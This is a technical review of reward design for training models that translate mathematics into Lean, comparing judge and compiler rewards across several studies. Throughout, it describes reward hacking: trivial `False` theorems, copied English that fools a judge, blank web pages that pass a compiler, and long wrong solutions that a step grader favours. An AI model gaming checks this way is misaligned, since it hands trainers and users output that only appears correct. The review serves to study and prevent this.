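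**Easier problems.** A trainer can also start with, or keep only, problems that the model sometimes gets right. *MathForm*, which uses the yes-or-no product, sampled about 20,000 problems that had never passed during dataset construction and kept 3,000 that were hard but within the model's reach. During training, it also discarded every group in which all attempts passed or all failed.

Some problems are out of reach because the theorem must include an answer that the source doesn't give. If a source asks for the value of the infinite series with terms k²/2ᵏ, a translator needs the answer, 6, to write the theorem. Su and colleagues took such answers from reference translations and added them to the prompts. Without the answers, reinforcement learning from the base model produced consistently poor translations of these problems.

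The judge's approval is also more reliable on easier problems. Suppose the judge has recall and specificity of 0.9, and half of 1,000 compiling outputs are faithful. It accepts 450 faithful outputs and 50 unfaithful ones. If only 5% are faithful, it accepts 45 faithful outputs and 95 unfaithful ones. So on hard problems, most of the rare accepted outputs that GRPO reinforces so strongly may be unfaithful.

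This remedy still depends on the judge, whose verdicts determine which problems count as within reach. If the judge always rejects the correct translation of a problem, the filter removes that problem as impossible. The filter can also keep a problem because the judge sometimes accepts a wrong translation, which makes the problem look suitably hard. And because the model trains only on problems it can already translate some of the time, it never trains on the hardest ones.

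### Mathesis

*Mathesis* adds two rewards with equal weight, R = R_sem + R_ver. R_ver is 1 if Lean accepts the statement, and R_sem is 1 if a language model judges the translation "Appropriate". Lean's verdict is not a gate, because a statement that Lean rejects still earns 1 if the judge approves it. An unfaithful statement that compiles also earns 1. Yu and colleagues describe the sum as simple and effective, and support it with their system's overall performance.

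The evaluation uses a stricter rule. LeanScorer, which judges a translation part by part, gives a score of zero if it finds even one major inconsistency. On a sample of Gaokao problems with human labels, a simpler judge that gives one overall verdict accepted every faithful translation, but 27% of the translations it accepted were unfaithful, compared with 6% of those LeanScorer accepted.

Yu and colleagues started from an existing translator, Kimina-Autoformalizer, and applied GRPO with 14 attempts per problem. They then added a second stage of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. For this stage, they had a prover attempt only the statements that passed both the type check and a check of meaning, and counted those it proved as better. This stage does use Lean as a gate, but it risks favouring unfaithful statements that the judge misses,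 since these may be easier to prove than the correct ones.

The table gives their results for one attempt at each Gaokao problem.

| Model | Compiled | Compiled and accepted by LeanScorer | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| After GRPO | 88% | 45% | 43% |
| After both stages | 93% | 50% | 43% |

With six attempts, the share of problems with an accepted translation rose from 49% to 67% after GRPO and 71% after both stages. The accepted share of compiling outputs also rose after GRPO, from 42% to 51%. Outputs that compiled but failed on meaning became more common too, as one would expect from a reward that gives them credit. But this does not show that the sum caused the increase. In Su and colleagues' experiment, which used a product, the gap between compiling and accepted outputs also grew, from 20.8 to 26.2 percentage points, because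 far more outputs compiled.

Yu and colleagues also found statements whose conclusion was `True`, with the content of the problem placed among the hypotheses. Such a statement compiles and has a trivial proof, and LeanScorer sometimes accepted it. The summed reward gives it at least one point. Kimina-Autoformalizer also produced statements like this, so the pattern may predate the new reward. Yu and colleagues excluded these statements from their results for complete proofs.

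### ReForm

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ReForm*, trained a model to write a statement, criticise it and revise it within a single output. The final statement earns 1 only if Lean accepts it and a judge finds it consistent with the problem, so this part of the reward is the product of the two checks. Each critique also earns 1 or 0, depending on whether another judge considers its diagnosis accurate. Without this second reward, the model could learn to write empty critiques.

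The two kinds of reward meet in a running total, calculated backwards from the end of the output:

Gₜ = clip(rₜ + γ·Gₜ₊₁, 0, 1)

Here rₜ is the reward for the critique in round t, and the last G is the reward for the final statement. The factor γ, at most 1, reduces the influence of later rounds, and "clip" replaces any total above 1 with 1. Training then uses Gₜ for both the statement and the critique the model wrote in round t.

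Without clipping, the model could get more reward by prolonging a failure than by succeeding quickly, because accurate critiques are rewarded even if the final statement is wrong. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the model writes three accurate critiques followed by a wrong final statement. The unclipped totals for the three rounds would be 2.71, 1.9 and 1. An output with one accurate critique and a correct final statement would get only 1.9 for its single round and 1 for the statement. Clipping limits each of these totals to at most 1.

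Chen and colleagues tested these choices on four sets of problems. The figures are the percentages of final statements that compiled and that a judge found faithful.

| Version | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 62.3 | 49.4 | 30.0 |
| No reward for critiques | 87.7 | 65.6 | 52.1 | 40.0 |
| Full reward | 87.7 | 65.6 | 57.3 | 46.7 |
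| Full reward without clipping | 84.0 | 59.6 | 48.9 | 26.7 |

Without clipping, reinforcement learning made the model worse on all four sets. The critique rewards made no difference on miniF2F and ProofNet but added 5.2 points on PutnamBench. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so its gain of 6.7 points is two problems.

The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 64.3% over the four sets, against 49.5% for the best earlier translator of that size. About half of this lead was already present after supervised training on 447,508 worked examples, before reinforcement learning. The judge for these scores, Qwen3-235B, had also graded the critiques during training, so it was not fully independent. However, human experts found 86.1% of the final statements correct on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet, close to the judge's 87.7% and 65.6%.

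### Comparing the designs

*MathForm* tested these translators under one judge, with eight attempts per problem. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

| Model | Reward | At least one compiled | At least one also accepted |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | Starting point for Mathesis | 73.2% | 34.4% |
| Mathesis, both stages | Sum, then preferences | 76.2% | 35.0% |
| ReForm, 8 billion parameters | Product plus critique rewards | 81.8% | 66.2% |
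| MathForm, supervised only | None | 84.4% | 66.5% |
| MathForm, final | Product | 88.1% | 72.4% |

Mathesis improved on its starting model by 3.0 points in compilation and only 0.6 in meaning, while MathForm's reinforcement learning added 3.7 points in compilation and 5.8 in meaning. This difference would fit the summed reward having mostly taught Mathesis to compile, but Su and colleagues' measurements are evidence against that. With one attempt per problem, they found that Mathesis compiled no more often than Kimina-Autoformalizer on Gaokao-Formal but beat it on meaning by 5.2 points. On PutnamBench, Mathesis was ahead by 9.5 points in compilation and 6.2 in meaning.

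The projects also differ in their base models, training data and judges, so comparing them does not show how much the formula matters. The main argument for the product is the arithmetic of the group advantage.

### The order of the checks

When the reward is a product, the harness can run Lean first and call the judge only on outputs that type-check, as Su and colleagues do. In the group of eight above, this takes four judge calls instead of eight.

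The learned model is often the slow part of a reward. In *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, computing the reward took an average of 23.5 seconds per training step, or about two hours over 323 steps, mostly to translate the Lean back into English. Running Lean first saves time because outputs that Lean rejects don't need to go to the learned model, but the saving shrinks as the model being trained improves and Lean rejects fewer outputs. On Gaokao-Formal, Lean rejected 38% of the outputs from Su and colleagues' model after supervised training and 22% after reinforcement learning.

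A sum needs these calls because it rewards the judge's approval even when Lean rejects the output. If the harness counted every skipped grade as 0, the equal-weight sum would become a ladder with a = 0.5. In the group of eight, the three compiling but unfaithful outputs would then get +0.54 instead of +0.21, because the two outputs that passed only the judge would no longer raise the average.

Running Lean first also keeps ill-formed text away from the judge, which might otherwise guess at the intended meaning and approve it. The judge's accuracy then matters only for statements that type-check. But these can still contain comments aimed at the judge, so the harness has to remove the comments before the judge sees the statement.

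## What models learn when the gate or the judge is removed

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test of rewarding the product of the two checks. They trained a translator with both checks, then trained it again with one or the other left out. Their full reward is the yes-or-no product, and the harness strips comments and metadata from the Lean code before the judge sees it.

### Training on 859 problems without translations

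The training problems came from miniF2F and ProofNet. GRPO sampled four outputs per problem, and DeepSeek-V3 was the judge. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, graded the finished translators. Because miniF2F and ProofNet had been used for training, the team also built uproof, a collection of 5,273 problems from 14 undergraduate textbooks, and tested on 1,000 of them.

The table compares versions of one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The supervised version learned from Lean Workbook, and the reinforcement-learning version started from the original model rather than the supervised one. Each cell gives the share of single attempts that compiled, then the share that the evaluator also accepted.

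| Training | miniF2F | ProofNet | uproof |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 34.22%, 22.54% | 6.73%, 4.04% | 3.7%, 2.4% |
| Supervised | 88.32%, 56.35% | 35.85%, 18.87% | 20.4%, 7.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.56%, 57.58% | 35.58%, 26.15% | 18.6%, 9.6% |

On ProofNet, outputs from the two trained versions compile about equally often, but the evaluator accepted 73% of the compiling outputs after reinforcement learning and 53% after supervised training. On uproof, the only set that was new to the model, the version trained with reinforcement learning leads by about two points with one attempt and by 12.4 points with sixteen (33.6% against 21.2%).

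Models learn Mathlib's vocabulary, among other things, from the gate. Without special training, GPT-4o produced output that compiled for only 4% of ProofNet exercises. In one example it kept the meaning of the exercise but wrote `is_open` where Mathlib has `IsOpen`.

The method needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Only 0.2% of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct's attempts on uproof compiled, so Huang and colleagues first trained it on 1,000 supervised examples. They also applied their reward to RAutoformalizer, an existing translator trained on 243,000 pairs. Its score on uproof rose from 6.2% to 11.9% with one attempt per problem, but only from 24.4% to 25.7% with sixteen. Training mostly improved the first attempt on problems the model could already translate within sixteen.

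### Removing one of the two checks

The next table shows the results on ProofNet when the reward contained only Lean's verdict, only the judge's, or both.

| Reward | Compiled | Judged consistent | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lean only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge only | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0% |
| Lean and judge | 35.58% | 57.14% | 26.15% |

One exercise in the set is to prove that a holomorphic (complex-differentiable) function on an open set is constant if its imaginary part is constant. Huang and colleagues give these outputs from the two reduced rewards:

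```lean
-- Lean only
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry

-- Judge only
holomorphic_open_omega f Ω → Re_constant f → Constant f := sorry
```

The first output is valid Lean. A short statement has fewer places for an error than a long one, so early in training it compiles more often and gets a positive advantage. Once all four attempts compile, every advantage is zero. The training also had no penalty for drifting from the original model, so nothing moved the translator away from its empty answer.

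The second output isn't Lean. It has no `theorem` keyword, and its terms are English phrases joined by arrows. The model had learned to copy wording from the problem into its answer, which is the safest way to satisfy a judge that checks only meaning. Stripping the comments did not help, because the copied text was in the answer itself. The judge accepted about three quarters of the outputs, even though its prompt told it to reject anything in a "weird format", and only one of the 371 ProofNet outputs compiled.

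With both checks in place, neither collapse occurred. The percentages correspond to 97 outputs that passed both checks, 115 that only the judge accepted and 35 that only Lean accepted. At the end of training, the gate was still rejecting more than half of the outputs that the judge accepted, because they were not legal Lean. A weighted sum would have rewarded all 150 outputs that passed only one check.

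A translation can avoid both collapses and still be unfaithful. Huang and colleagues' example for the full reward looks like a serious attempt at the same exercise, but one hypothesis, apparently meant to express that f is holomorphic, requires every set of complex numbers to be open. A single point is not an open set, so no function satisfies the hypothesis and the theorem is vacuous. The hypothesis about the imaginary part adds nothing, because it only requires f(z) and f(w) to have the same imaginary part whenever f(z) = f(w), which is true of every function. The paper presents the example as a typical output and does not state whether it passed the two checks.

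### The judge's error rates

The team measured recall by counting how many of the reference translations from miniF2F and ProofNet each judge accepted. For specificity, they had a language model add, remove or change conditions and conclusions, and counted how many of the altered statements the judge rejected.

| Judge | miniF2F recall | miniF2F specificity | ProofNet recall | ProofNet specificity |
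|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.29% | 92.22% | 78.59% | 79.68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.52% | 98.57% | 76.82% | 93.53% |
| GPT-4o | 84.22% | 97.95% | 72.51% | 90.84% |

All three judges do worse on the undergraduate problems. Some of the lost recall may come from ProofNet itself, which contains unfaithful references that a good judge should reject. The specificity figures depend on deliberate alterations, which may be easier to spot than a translator's own mistakes.

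These rates make it risky to sample eight translations and keep any that the judge accepts. Qwen's specificity on ProofNet is 0.797, so if its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects all eight translations when all are wrong is 0.797⁸, or about 0.16. Huang and colleagues give 16.25% for ProofNet and 52.31% for miniF2F. Both figures are exact eighth powers of the single-verdict rates, so they appear to be calculated rather than measured.

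Because of this risk, when they test with several attempts, they send the evaluator only the first output that compiles. Training lacks this protection because every output that compiles gets its own verdict. If four translations of a ProofNet problem compile and are all wrong, DeepSeek-V3 accepts at least one about 23% of the time (1 − 0.9353⁴), again assuming its verdicts are independent. When it accepts exactly one, that output gets an advantage of +1.73.

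### The human audit

Since language models graded the translator's outputs in both training and testing, Huang and colleagues checked whether it had learned to produce wrong translations that the judge accepted. They manually reviewed 100 samples from each of two translators and compared their results with the evaluator's. The percentages are shares of outputs that compiled.

| Translator | Accepted by people | Accepted by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Gap, in points |
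|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RAutoformalizer | 25.0% | 37.4% | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder after reinforcement learning | 38.8% | 50.4% | 11.6 |

The evaluator overrated both translators by about the same amount, and the team concluded that there was no evidence of reward hacking. A sample of 100 is enough to rule out a collapse like the ones in the ablation, where nearly everything the judge accepted was worthless, but not a moderate effect. The 95% margin on the difference between the two overestimates is about ±14 points, so reward hacking could have increased that difference by ten points without being detected.

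Equal gaps are also weaker evidence than they seem. A judge with fixed error rates should overrate a better translator less, because there are fewer wrong outputs for it to accept. A judge with Qwen's recall and specificity on ProofNet would accept about 35% of RAutoformalizer's compiling outputs and 43% of the other translator's. The actual figures are about 2.5 and 7.5 points higher, respectively. The increase from 2.5 to 7.5 points is well within the margin of error, but reward hacking would also produce an increase.

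Another weakness of the comparison is that RAutoformalizer is a different model, not the same model before training. The evaluator also differed from the judge that supplied the reward, so the audit could miss errors that fool only DeepSeek-V3.

An additional test partly fills this gap. Huang and colleagues had three models grade the outputs of RAutoformalizer and of their own translator based on DeepSeek-Math.

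| Evaluator | ProofNet | uproof |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.68% → 31.81% | 6.2% → 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 16.98% → 27.49% | 4.7% → 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.52% → 26.68% | 5.1% → 5.4% |

The measured improvement was smallest when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge. If the translator had learned tricks that worked only on DeepSeek-V3, the improvement should have been largest there. This is reasonable evidence against the idea that the translator exploited that particular judge, but it also weakens the main result. On the unfamiliar problems of uproof, the gain shrinks to three problems in a thousand.

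Huang and colleagues also trained a version of the Coder model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge. The same judge then scored the trained model, so the scores may be too high.

| Judge in training | uproof, one attempt | uproof, sixteen attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.6%, 9.6% | 66.7%, 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.5%, 11.7% | 79.8%, 31.3% |

As before, each cell gives the share of outputs that compiled, then the share that both compiled and were accepted. The version trained with the weaker judge compiles more often, but its own judge accepts only about 40% of its compiling outputs, compared with about 51% for the other version. Training with a judge that misses more errors seems to move the translator part of the way towards what it learns with no judge.

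### Web pages that compile but are blank

The same trade-off appears in ordinary programming. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write small web apps with React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces. In one experiment, the reward came only from a compiler and a linter (a program that flags suspicious code). The share of apps that compiled rose to about 74%, but their visual quality, which a model graded from screenshots, did not improve.

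The model had found a skeleton that satisfied both tools. In one example, a crop-rotation planner, it wrote a heading, two labelled input boxes and a button, then filled the rest with repeated, meaningless words. The browser displayed a blank page.

Adding a judge that graded whether the source code did the task removed this behaviour. Adding a second judge, which graded the screenshot, improved results less. A different model made the final comparisons, so the gain isn't limited to scores from the judge used in training. Yang and colleagues generally ran each configuration once, and they used only small models.

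Yang and colleagues add the parts of their reward together, with a large penalty for code that fails to compile, so a heavily weighted judge score can counteract that penalty. When the visual judge also penalised individual lines of code at full weight, the compile rate ended 23.6 points below its peak. At a fifth of that weight, the drop was 10.8 points. When the judge scored the screenshot before seeing the code, the drop was 2.0 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger drops to noise and bias in the judge's line-by-line grades.

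### Back-translation without a compiler

*Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* used a reward with no gate. The reward compared the source with a second model's back-translation, and a perfect score was 1. Besides outputs that simply repeated the source, the study's hand-picked examples show several other ways the score could rise without a better translation.

In the first example, the source is about writing every non-negative integer k as a² + b² − c². Before reinforcement learning, the translator named its theorem `prove` and scored 0.718. Afterwards, it wrote the same statement under the name `prove_for_every_nonnegative_integer_k` and scored 1.000. The second model had returned the Lean code when the theorem had its old name, but returned the source sentence in English when it had the new one. A theorem's name doesn't affect its meaning, so a harness that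 uses back-translation should replace the name with a neutral one.

Another example is to prove that 1 − a/b − c/d > 1/1983³ for positive integers a, b, c and d with a + c ≤ 1982 and a/b + c/d < 1. The translator made all four variables natural numbers, so Lean rounds each fraction down to 0 and the conclusion becomes 1 > 0. This statement scored 0.988. The version from before reinforcement learning has the same fault but scored 0.590, and again the main difference is in the names. A type check would not have caught the fault, because both versions are well typed.

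The missing type check would have caught an error in a third output, about a convergent sequence. The output's score rose from 0.090 to 0.791, and the new version restored a condition that the old one had omitted. But the new version also dropped the line that makes names such as `Tendsto` and `atTop` available, so Lean would reject it as written.

The study also scored a larger, 9-billion-parameter model that had received only supervised training. This model kept writing mathematical reasoning in English instead of Lean, yet its average score was 0.585, higher than the 0.513 of the smaller supervised model, which did write Lean. No reward had taught the larger model to write in English, but training on this score would have encouraged it. The judge-only translator of Huang and colleagues learned to exploit the same loophole.

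### Grading the steps without checking the answer

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) used mathematics problems with known answers, so a program could check the final answer while a learned process reward model graded each step of the reasoning. The paper compared a reward based on the final answer with one that ignored the answer and multiplied the step grades together.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the step grades alone reached 31.16% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 71.11% when the reward checked only the answer. Accuracy was 71.00% when the step grades were used only for problems on which every attempt had failed. At 7 billion parameters, the two rewards gave almost the same accuracy, 92.00% for the step grades alone and 92.33% for the answer check. The larger model's training adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may have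 limited how much the model could change.

The paper's clearest graph of reward hacking shows step grades rising quickly while the share of correct answers stays flat. However, the graph covers only problems that the model had failed completely after an initial round of training, and correctness on these stayed near zero under every method. A second process reward model that was not used in training provides better evidence.

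| Reward in training | Grade from the training model | Grade from the outside model | Correct answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Step grades alone | 0.5081 | 0.0331 | 1.7% |
| Step grades only when all attempts fail | 0.2011 | 0.1424 | 1.6% |

The first system had learned to produce answers that one particular grader scored highly. Among its wrong answers, those with high grades tended to be longer and have more steps than those with low grades. The outside model gave the second system much higher grades than the first, although the second system was correct no more often, so those grades don't measure correctness either.

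A model can learn something useful even from a reward it has hacked. When Agrawal and colleagues trained only on the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, the model trained with step grades alone scored 64.52% on GSM8K, compared with 49.43% for the one trained with the answer check alone. The answer check almost never gives a reward on such hard problems, so training with an imperfect grader worked better than training with almost no reward.

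### How far the cases are comparable

In each case, training raised the quantity in the reward, while a property outside the reward stayed poor or got worse.

| Task | What earned the reward | What the reward left out | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean statements | Compiling | Meaning | One trivial statement |
| Lean statements | A judge's approval | Compiling | Wording copied from the problem |
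| Web apps | Compiler and linter results | What the page shows | Skeletons that render as blank pages |
| Lean statements | Similarity after back-translation | Compiling | Descriptive names, sometimes invalid Lean |
| Mathematics solutions | Grades for each step | The final answer | Long, orderly, wrong solutions |

The evidence is strongest for the first two rows and the web apps, where the researchers changed the reward and saw the behaviour appear or disappear. The back-translation study never trained a version with the compiler added, so we can only infer from its examples how much a gate would have helped.

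The formal checks also differ in strength. The web compiler accepted visibly broken code, and a stricter test, such as rejecting blank pages, would have stopped that trick without a judge. Lean correctly accepted a theorem stating False, so a stricter compiler would not have changed that result.

VeriGate's answer check is stronger than either because it tests whether the solution reached the right result. The trainer then needs the learned grader only for guidance and can ignore it whenever some attempts succeed and others fail. A type check cannot replace a judge in this way, so the judge has to grade every output that compiles, including those from the best translators.

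## Replacing part of the judge's work with tests and proofs

Lean can check a translation against something formal, but not against an English sentence. If an expert has already translated the problem, Lean can check whether the two statements imply each other. If the problem asks for a program, Lean can run the specification on examples with known answers. If neither is available, a prover can still try to prove or disprove the translation. Each method leaves the judge less to decide, but relies on information that somebody has to get right first.

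### Equivalence to a trusted reference

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, introduced a test called BEq, short for Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence. Two statements pass if Lean can prove each from the other using a restricted set of proof commands. Suppose the source is "the product of two odd numbers is odd", R is an expert's translation, and a model has written P and Q:

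```lean
theorem R (a b : ℕ) : Odd a → Odd b → Odd (a * b) := sorry
theorem P (a b : ℕ) : Odd a ∧ Odd b → Odd (a * b) := sorry
theorem Q (a : ℕ)   : Odd a → Odd (a * a) := sorry
```

The "sorry" allows one statement to be assumed in the proof of another. Given R, the proof of P is `fun h => R a b h.1 h.2`, which splits P's hypothesis into its two halves and passes them to R. Given P, the proof of R is `fun ha hb => P a b ⟨ha, hb⟩`, which joins the two halves and passes them to P. P and R are therefore equivalent. Q covers only squares, so it follows from R by taking b = a but does not help prove R for two different numbers.

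However, any two theorems are provably equivalent, so a prover asked to derive R from Q could ignore Q and cite R from Mathlib. To prevent this, BEq limits the proof commands and requires the proof to mention the assumed statement. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang et al., 2025) uses the strictest version, which allows only `exact?`, a command that searches for a single library theorem or hypothesis that proves the goal.

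These limits make BEq miss many equivalent pairs. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) reports that BEq found 8 of 49 equivalent pairs from ProofNet and 47% of those from miniF2F, and wrongly accepted only one pair across both sets. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduced a variant, BEq+, which tries several fixed strategies in each direction. On ProofNetVerif, a set of human-labelled pairs, BEq+ found 48.3% of the equivalent pairs, compared with 30.9% for `exact?` alone.

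When Lean fails to find a proof that two statements are equivalent, the statements may differ, or the search may have missed a proof that exists. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) therefore adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". BEq+ returned "not equivalent" for 39.3% of the pairs that the paper groups as equivalent by consensus, although it had not shown a difference in any of them.

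A reward that counts every failed search as an error also trains the model to copy the expert's phrasing. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are faithful, but BEq accepts only the four that most resemble the reference. Those four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1.

### Equivalence and similarity as rewards

Wu and colleagues trained StepFun-Formalizer with BEq as a pass-or-fail reward, using human-written references. Their 32-billion-parameter model matched the reference on its first attempt for 40.5% of a selection of FormalMath problems and 26.7% of ProverBench problems. Because they used BEq for both training and scoring, we can't tell from these results whether the model learned BEq's biases as well as the mathematics.

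They also used BEq without references to build their training data. An existing translator wrote 16 versions of each problem, BEq sorted the legal ones into groups of equivalent statements, and they kept one statement from the largest group. This vote raised the translator's accuracy from 35.1% to 45.9% on the FormalMath selection, but only from 2.6% to 3.0% on CombiBench. A vote helps if correct translations agree with each other more often than wrong ones do, but if most attempts make the same mistake, it selects a wrong translation.

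Sorg (2025), in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization*, combined the type check with either BEq or a similarity score. The similarity score needs no reference. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Similarity is a weak measure of meaning because a tiny change in a formula can reverse the claim. Sorg's best model raised the share of first attempts that passed the type check from 17.29% to 26.01%, but BEq improved only modestly. Sorg also found that the penalty for drifting away from the original model, which Huang and colleagues left out, was important.

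BEq+ gives one verdict for both directions, so it treats a special case such as Q like an unrelated theorem. Jana and colleagues keep the directions separate so they can identify half matches. They also warn that if Lean can prove an easy reference by itself, BEq+ may accept a special case as equivalent.

### Auditing the proof

BEq limits the prover to keep out irrelevant proofs, but this also stops better provers from finding more of the genuine ones. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) lets any prover write the proof, then checks its steps. It allows four kinds of step from one statement to the other: logical rearrangement, rewriting with an equation or "if and only if" theorem from the library, a change of variables, and weakening, such as dropping part of a conclusion. A proof of R that cites Mathlib's theorem on odd products without using Q fails this check.

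GPT-5.6 Sol attempted proofs for 407 equivalent and 104 non-equivalent pairs. Under the two least restrictive prompts, it proved both directions for 43 and 45 of the non-equivalent pairs, but the audit accepted none of them. With the best prompt, the audit accepted 330 of the equivalent pairs (81.1%), compared with 245 for BEq+.

The perfect score on non-equivalent pairs is weaker evidence than it seems. All 104 pairs originally had the label "equivalent", and the team relabelled them after a review. The team reviewed most of them because its own tools had failed to accept them, so the audit was bound to reject those pairs. A separate set of 100 non-equivalent pairs is more informative. Li and colleagues' search without a language model accepted none of these, whereas BEq+ accepted 54. Half the pairs were built to test particular weaknesses, and the rest include all ten of BEq+'s known errors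 on the test data, so 54% is not its usual error rate.

### Probes in place of a reference

In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh propose a way to certify translations without a reference translation. A language model reads the source and writes probes, which are related claims labelled by whether they should follow from the source. For the theorem about maxima, a probe might state that x² has a maximum on the interval from 0 to 1. Another model translates the probes into Lean, and Lean tests how each one relates logically to the candidate translation.

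Many probes check for a particular mistake. To make one, a program alters the source, for instance by dropping a hypothesis, and the language model looks for a claim that follows from one version but not the other. The final score is 1 minus the weighted share of probes with an unexpected result. Candidates that score at least 0.93 pass, those between 0.78 and 0.93 go to a person, and the rest fail.

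In a pilot study of 400 machine translations, four classes of error, including swapped quantifiers, missing hypotheses and changed types, accounted for 94% of the unfaithful cases. In the same study, 19% of translations from graduate-level analysis had errors. The main test used a benchmark of 2,183 pairs with errors introduced by fixed rules. The table compares methods at a false-alarm rate of about 3%, except for the type check, whose rate was 2%.

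| Method | Unfaithful statements detected | Cost relative to a type check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Type check | 11.4% | 1 |
| Failure to find a proof | 41.2% | 18 |
| Language model as judge | 63.3% | 2 |
| Probes | 89.6% | 26 |
| Probes chosen adaptively | 89.4% | 8 |

On 384 translations with naturally occurring errors, the probes also agreed with experts more closely than the judge did (0.77 versus 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two experts agreed with each other at 0.81. Mohammad and Sheikh used the score to choose among four candidates and to prompt a repair when a candidate scored poorly. This lowered the share of unfaithful outputs from 19.4% to 10.3% without any training.

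However, the method has a logical gap when the source is a theorem, because everything that follows from a theorem is true. Lean can refute "the candidate implies this probe" only by showing that the probe is false, so it can never refute the implication for a correct probe, whatever the candidate means. Any provable candidate also implies any provable probe, so the probes can separate the real theorem about maxima from the trivial version with swapped quantifiers only because Lean's search stops after 30 seconds. Mohammad and Sheikh trace 63% of their false alarms on the natural errors to incomplete searches and expect stronger provers to help. But stronger provers would also make true statements harder to tell apart, unless something like Li and colleagues' audit checked that the proof needed the candidate.

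### Specifications that Lean can run

Program specifications can avoid this difficulty because a correct program gives particular outputs for particular inputs. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write Lean specifications from descriptions of programming exercises. In one exercise, the program receives a list of numbers and a positive whole number k, and must determine whether any run of two or more neighbouring numbers adds up to a multiple of k.

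| Part of the Lean file | In this exercise |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The list isn't empty, k is positive, and the numbers are within the stated limits |
| Declarative condition | The answer is "true" exactly when there are a start, an end and a whole number n such that the numbers in between add up to n × k |
| Executable condition | The same, but with the start and end limited to the length of the list and a divisibility test in place of n |
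| Agreement theorem | For every valid input and every possible answer, the two conditions give the same verdict |
| Tests | For the list 23, 2, 4, 6, 7 and k = 6, "true" is correct because 2 + 4 = 6, and "false" is incorrect |

The declarative condition describes a correct answer without giving a method for finding it. This makes it easier to compare with the exercise, but Lean cannot run it directly because n could be any of infinitely many whole numbers. The executable condition is a version that Lean can run. If the agreement theorem holds, the result of a test on the executable condition also applies to the declarative one. Earlier systems for Lean had to turn each test into a separate theorem and prove it.

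Lean can sometimes derive the executable twin from the declarative condition automatically, which guarantees that the two agree. This worked for 35.5% of the 3,037 LeetCode exercises that Wang and colleagues converted. For the others, a model wrote the twin separately, and the later proofs of agreement had a median length of 112 lines. Requiring such a proof for every training attempt would be impractical, so during training the theorem ends in "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The tests check only the precondition and the executable condition, so language-model judges have to assess the declarative condition.

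The pipeline fixes the tests before a model writes the specification. They include valid inputs with answers from an existing solution, valid inputs with wrong answers, and invalid inputs that the precondition should reject. The wrong answers matter because a specification that accepted every answer could pass all the other tests of its conditions. The model must copy the tests from its prompt into the Lean file, and the harness checks that it has not changed them.

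### The reward ladder

Before reinforcement learning, the 27-billion-parameter model wrote an acceptable specification on 18.7% of first attempts, and the 9-billion-parameter model on 10.1%. Wang and colleagues therefore gave partial rewards. The harness applies its checks in order, and the first check that fails determines the reward.

| Outcome for a specification | Reward |
|---|---:|
| Malformed answer, or test answers hard-coded into the specification | 0 |
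| Does not compile | 0.1 |
| Has too few real tests, or changes a frozen test | 0.1 |
| Fails a test | 0.2 |
| Passes the tests but restates an algorithm or the answers | 0.1 |
| Fails the judge of overall quality | 0.4 |
| States the right condition by listing all candidates | 0.4 |
| Passes everything | 1 |

A specification that doesn't compile gets a reward of 0.1, which no judge can raise. The type check therefore has much the same effect as a strict gate, which would give such a specification zero.

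A specification that restates an algorithm gets a lower reward than one that fails a test, even though it gets further through the checks, because a higher reward could make restating more likely. In a group of sixteen attempts where eight don't compile, four fail a test and four restate an algorithm, the values above give an average reward of 0.125. Restating an algorithm earns 0.1, which is 0.025 below the average, so it becomes less likely. If it earned 0.3, the average would be 0.175, and restating would become more likely because its reward would be 0.125 above the average. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they recalculated the rewards of real training attempts.

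Other rules block particular shortcuts. A test counts only if it uses something the model defined, which excludes tests such as `#guard true`. An output counts as a failure to compile if it adds an axiom, uses `native_decide`, or contains "sorry" outside the two theorems. An output that treats the test inputs as special cases receives a reward of 0. When the model practised repairing its own failed attempts, it received 0 if it returned one unchanged.

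With a pass-or-fail reward, the 27-billion-parameter model would have learned nothing from 37% of its groups of attempts on specification tasks, and the smaller model nothing from 47%, because no attempt in those groups passed every check. Under the ladder, rewards still differed within 87.9% of these groups for the larger model and 86.2% for the smaller one. Wang and colleagues did not train a version with a pass-or-fail reward, so it is unclear how much the ladder improved the final models.

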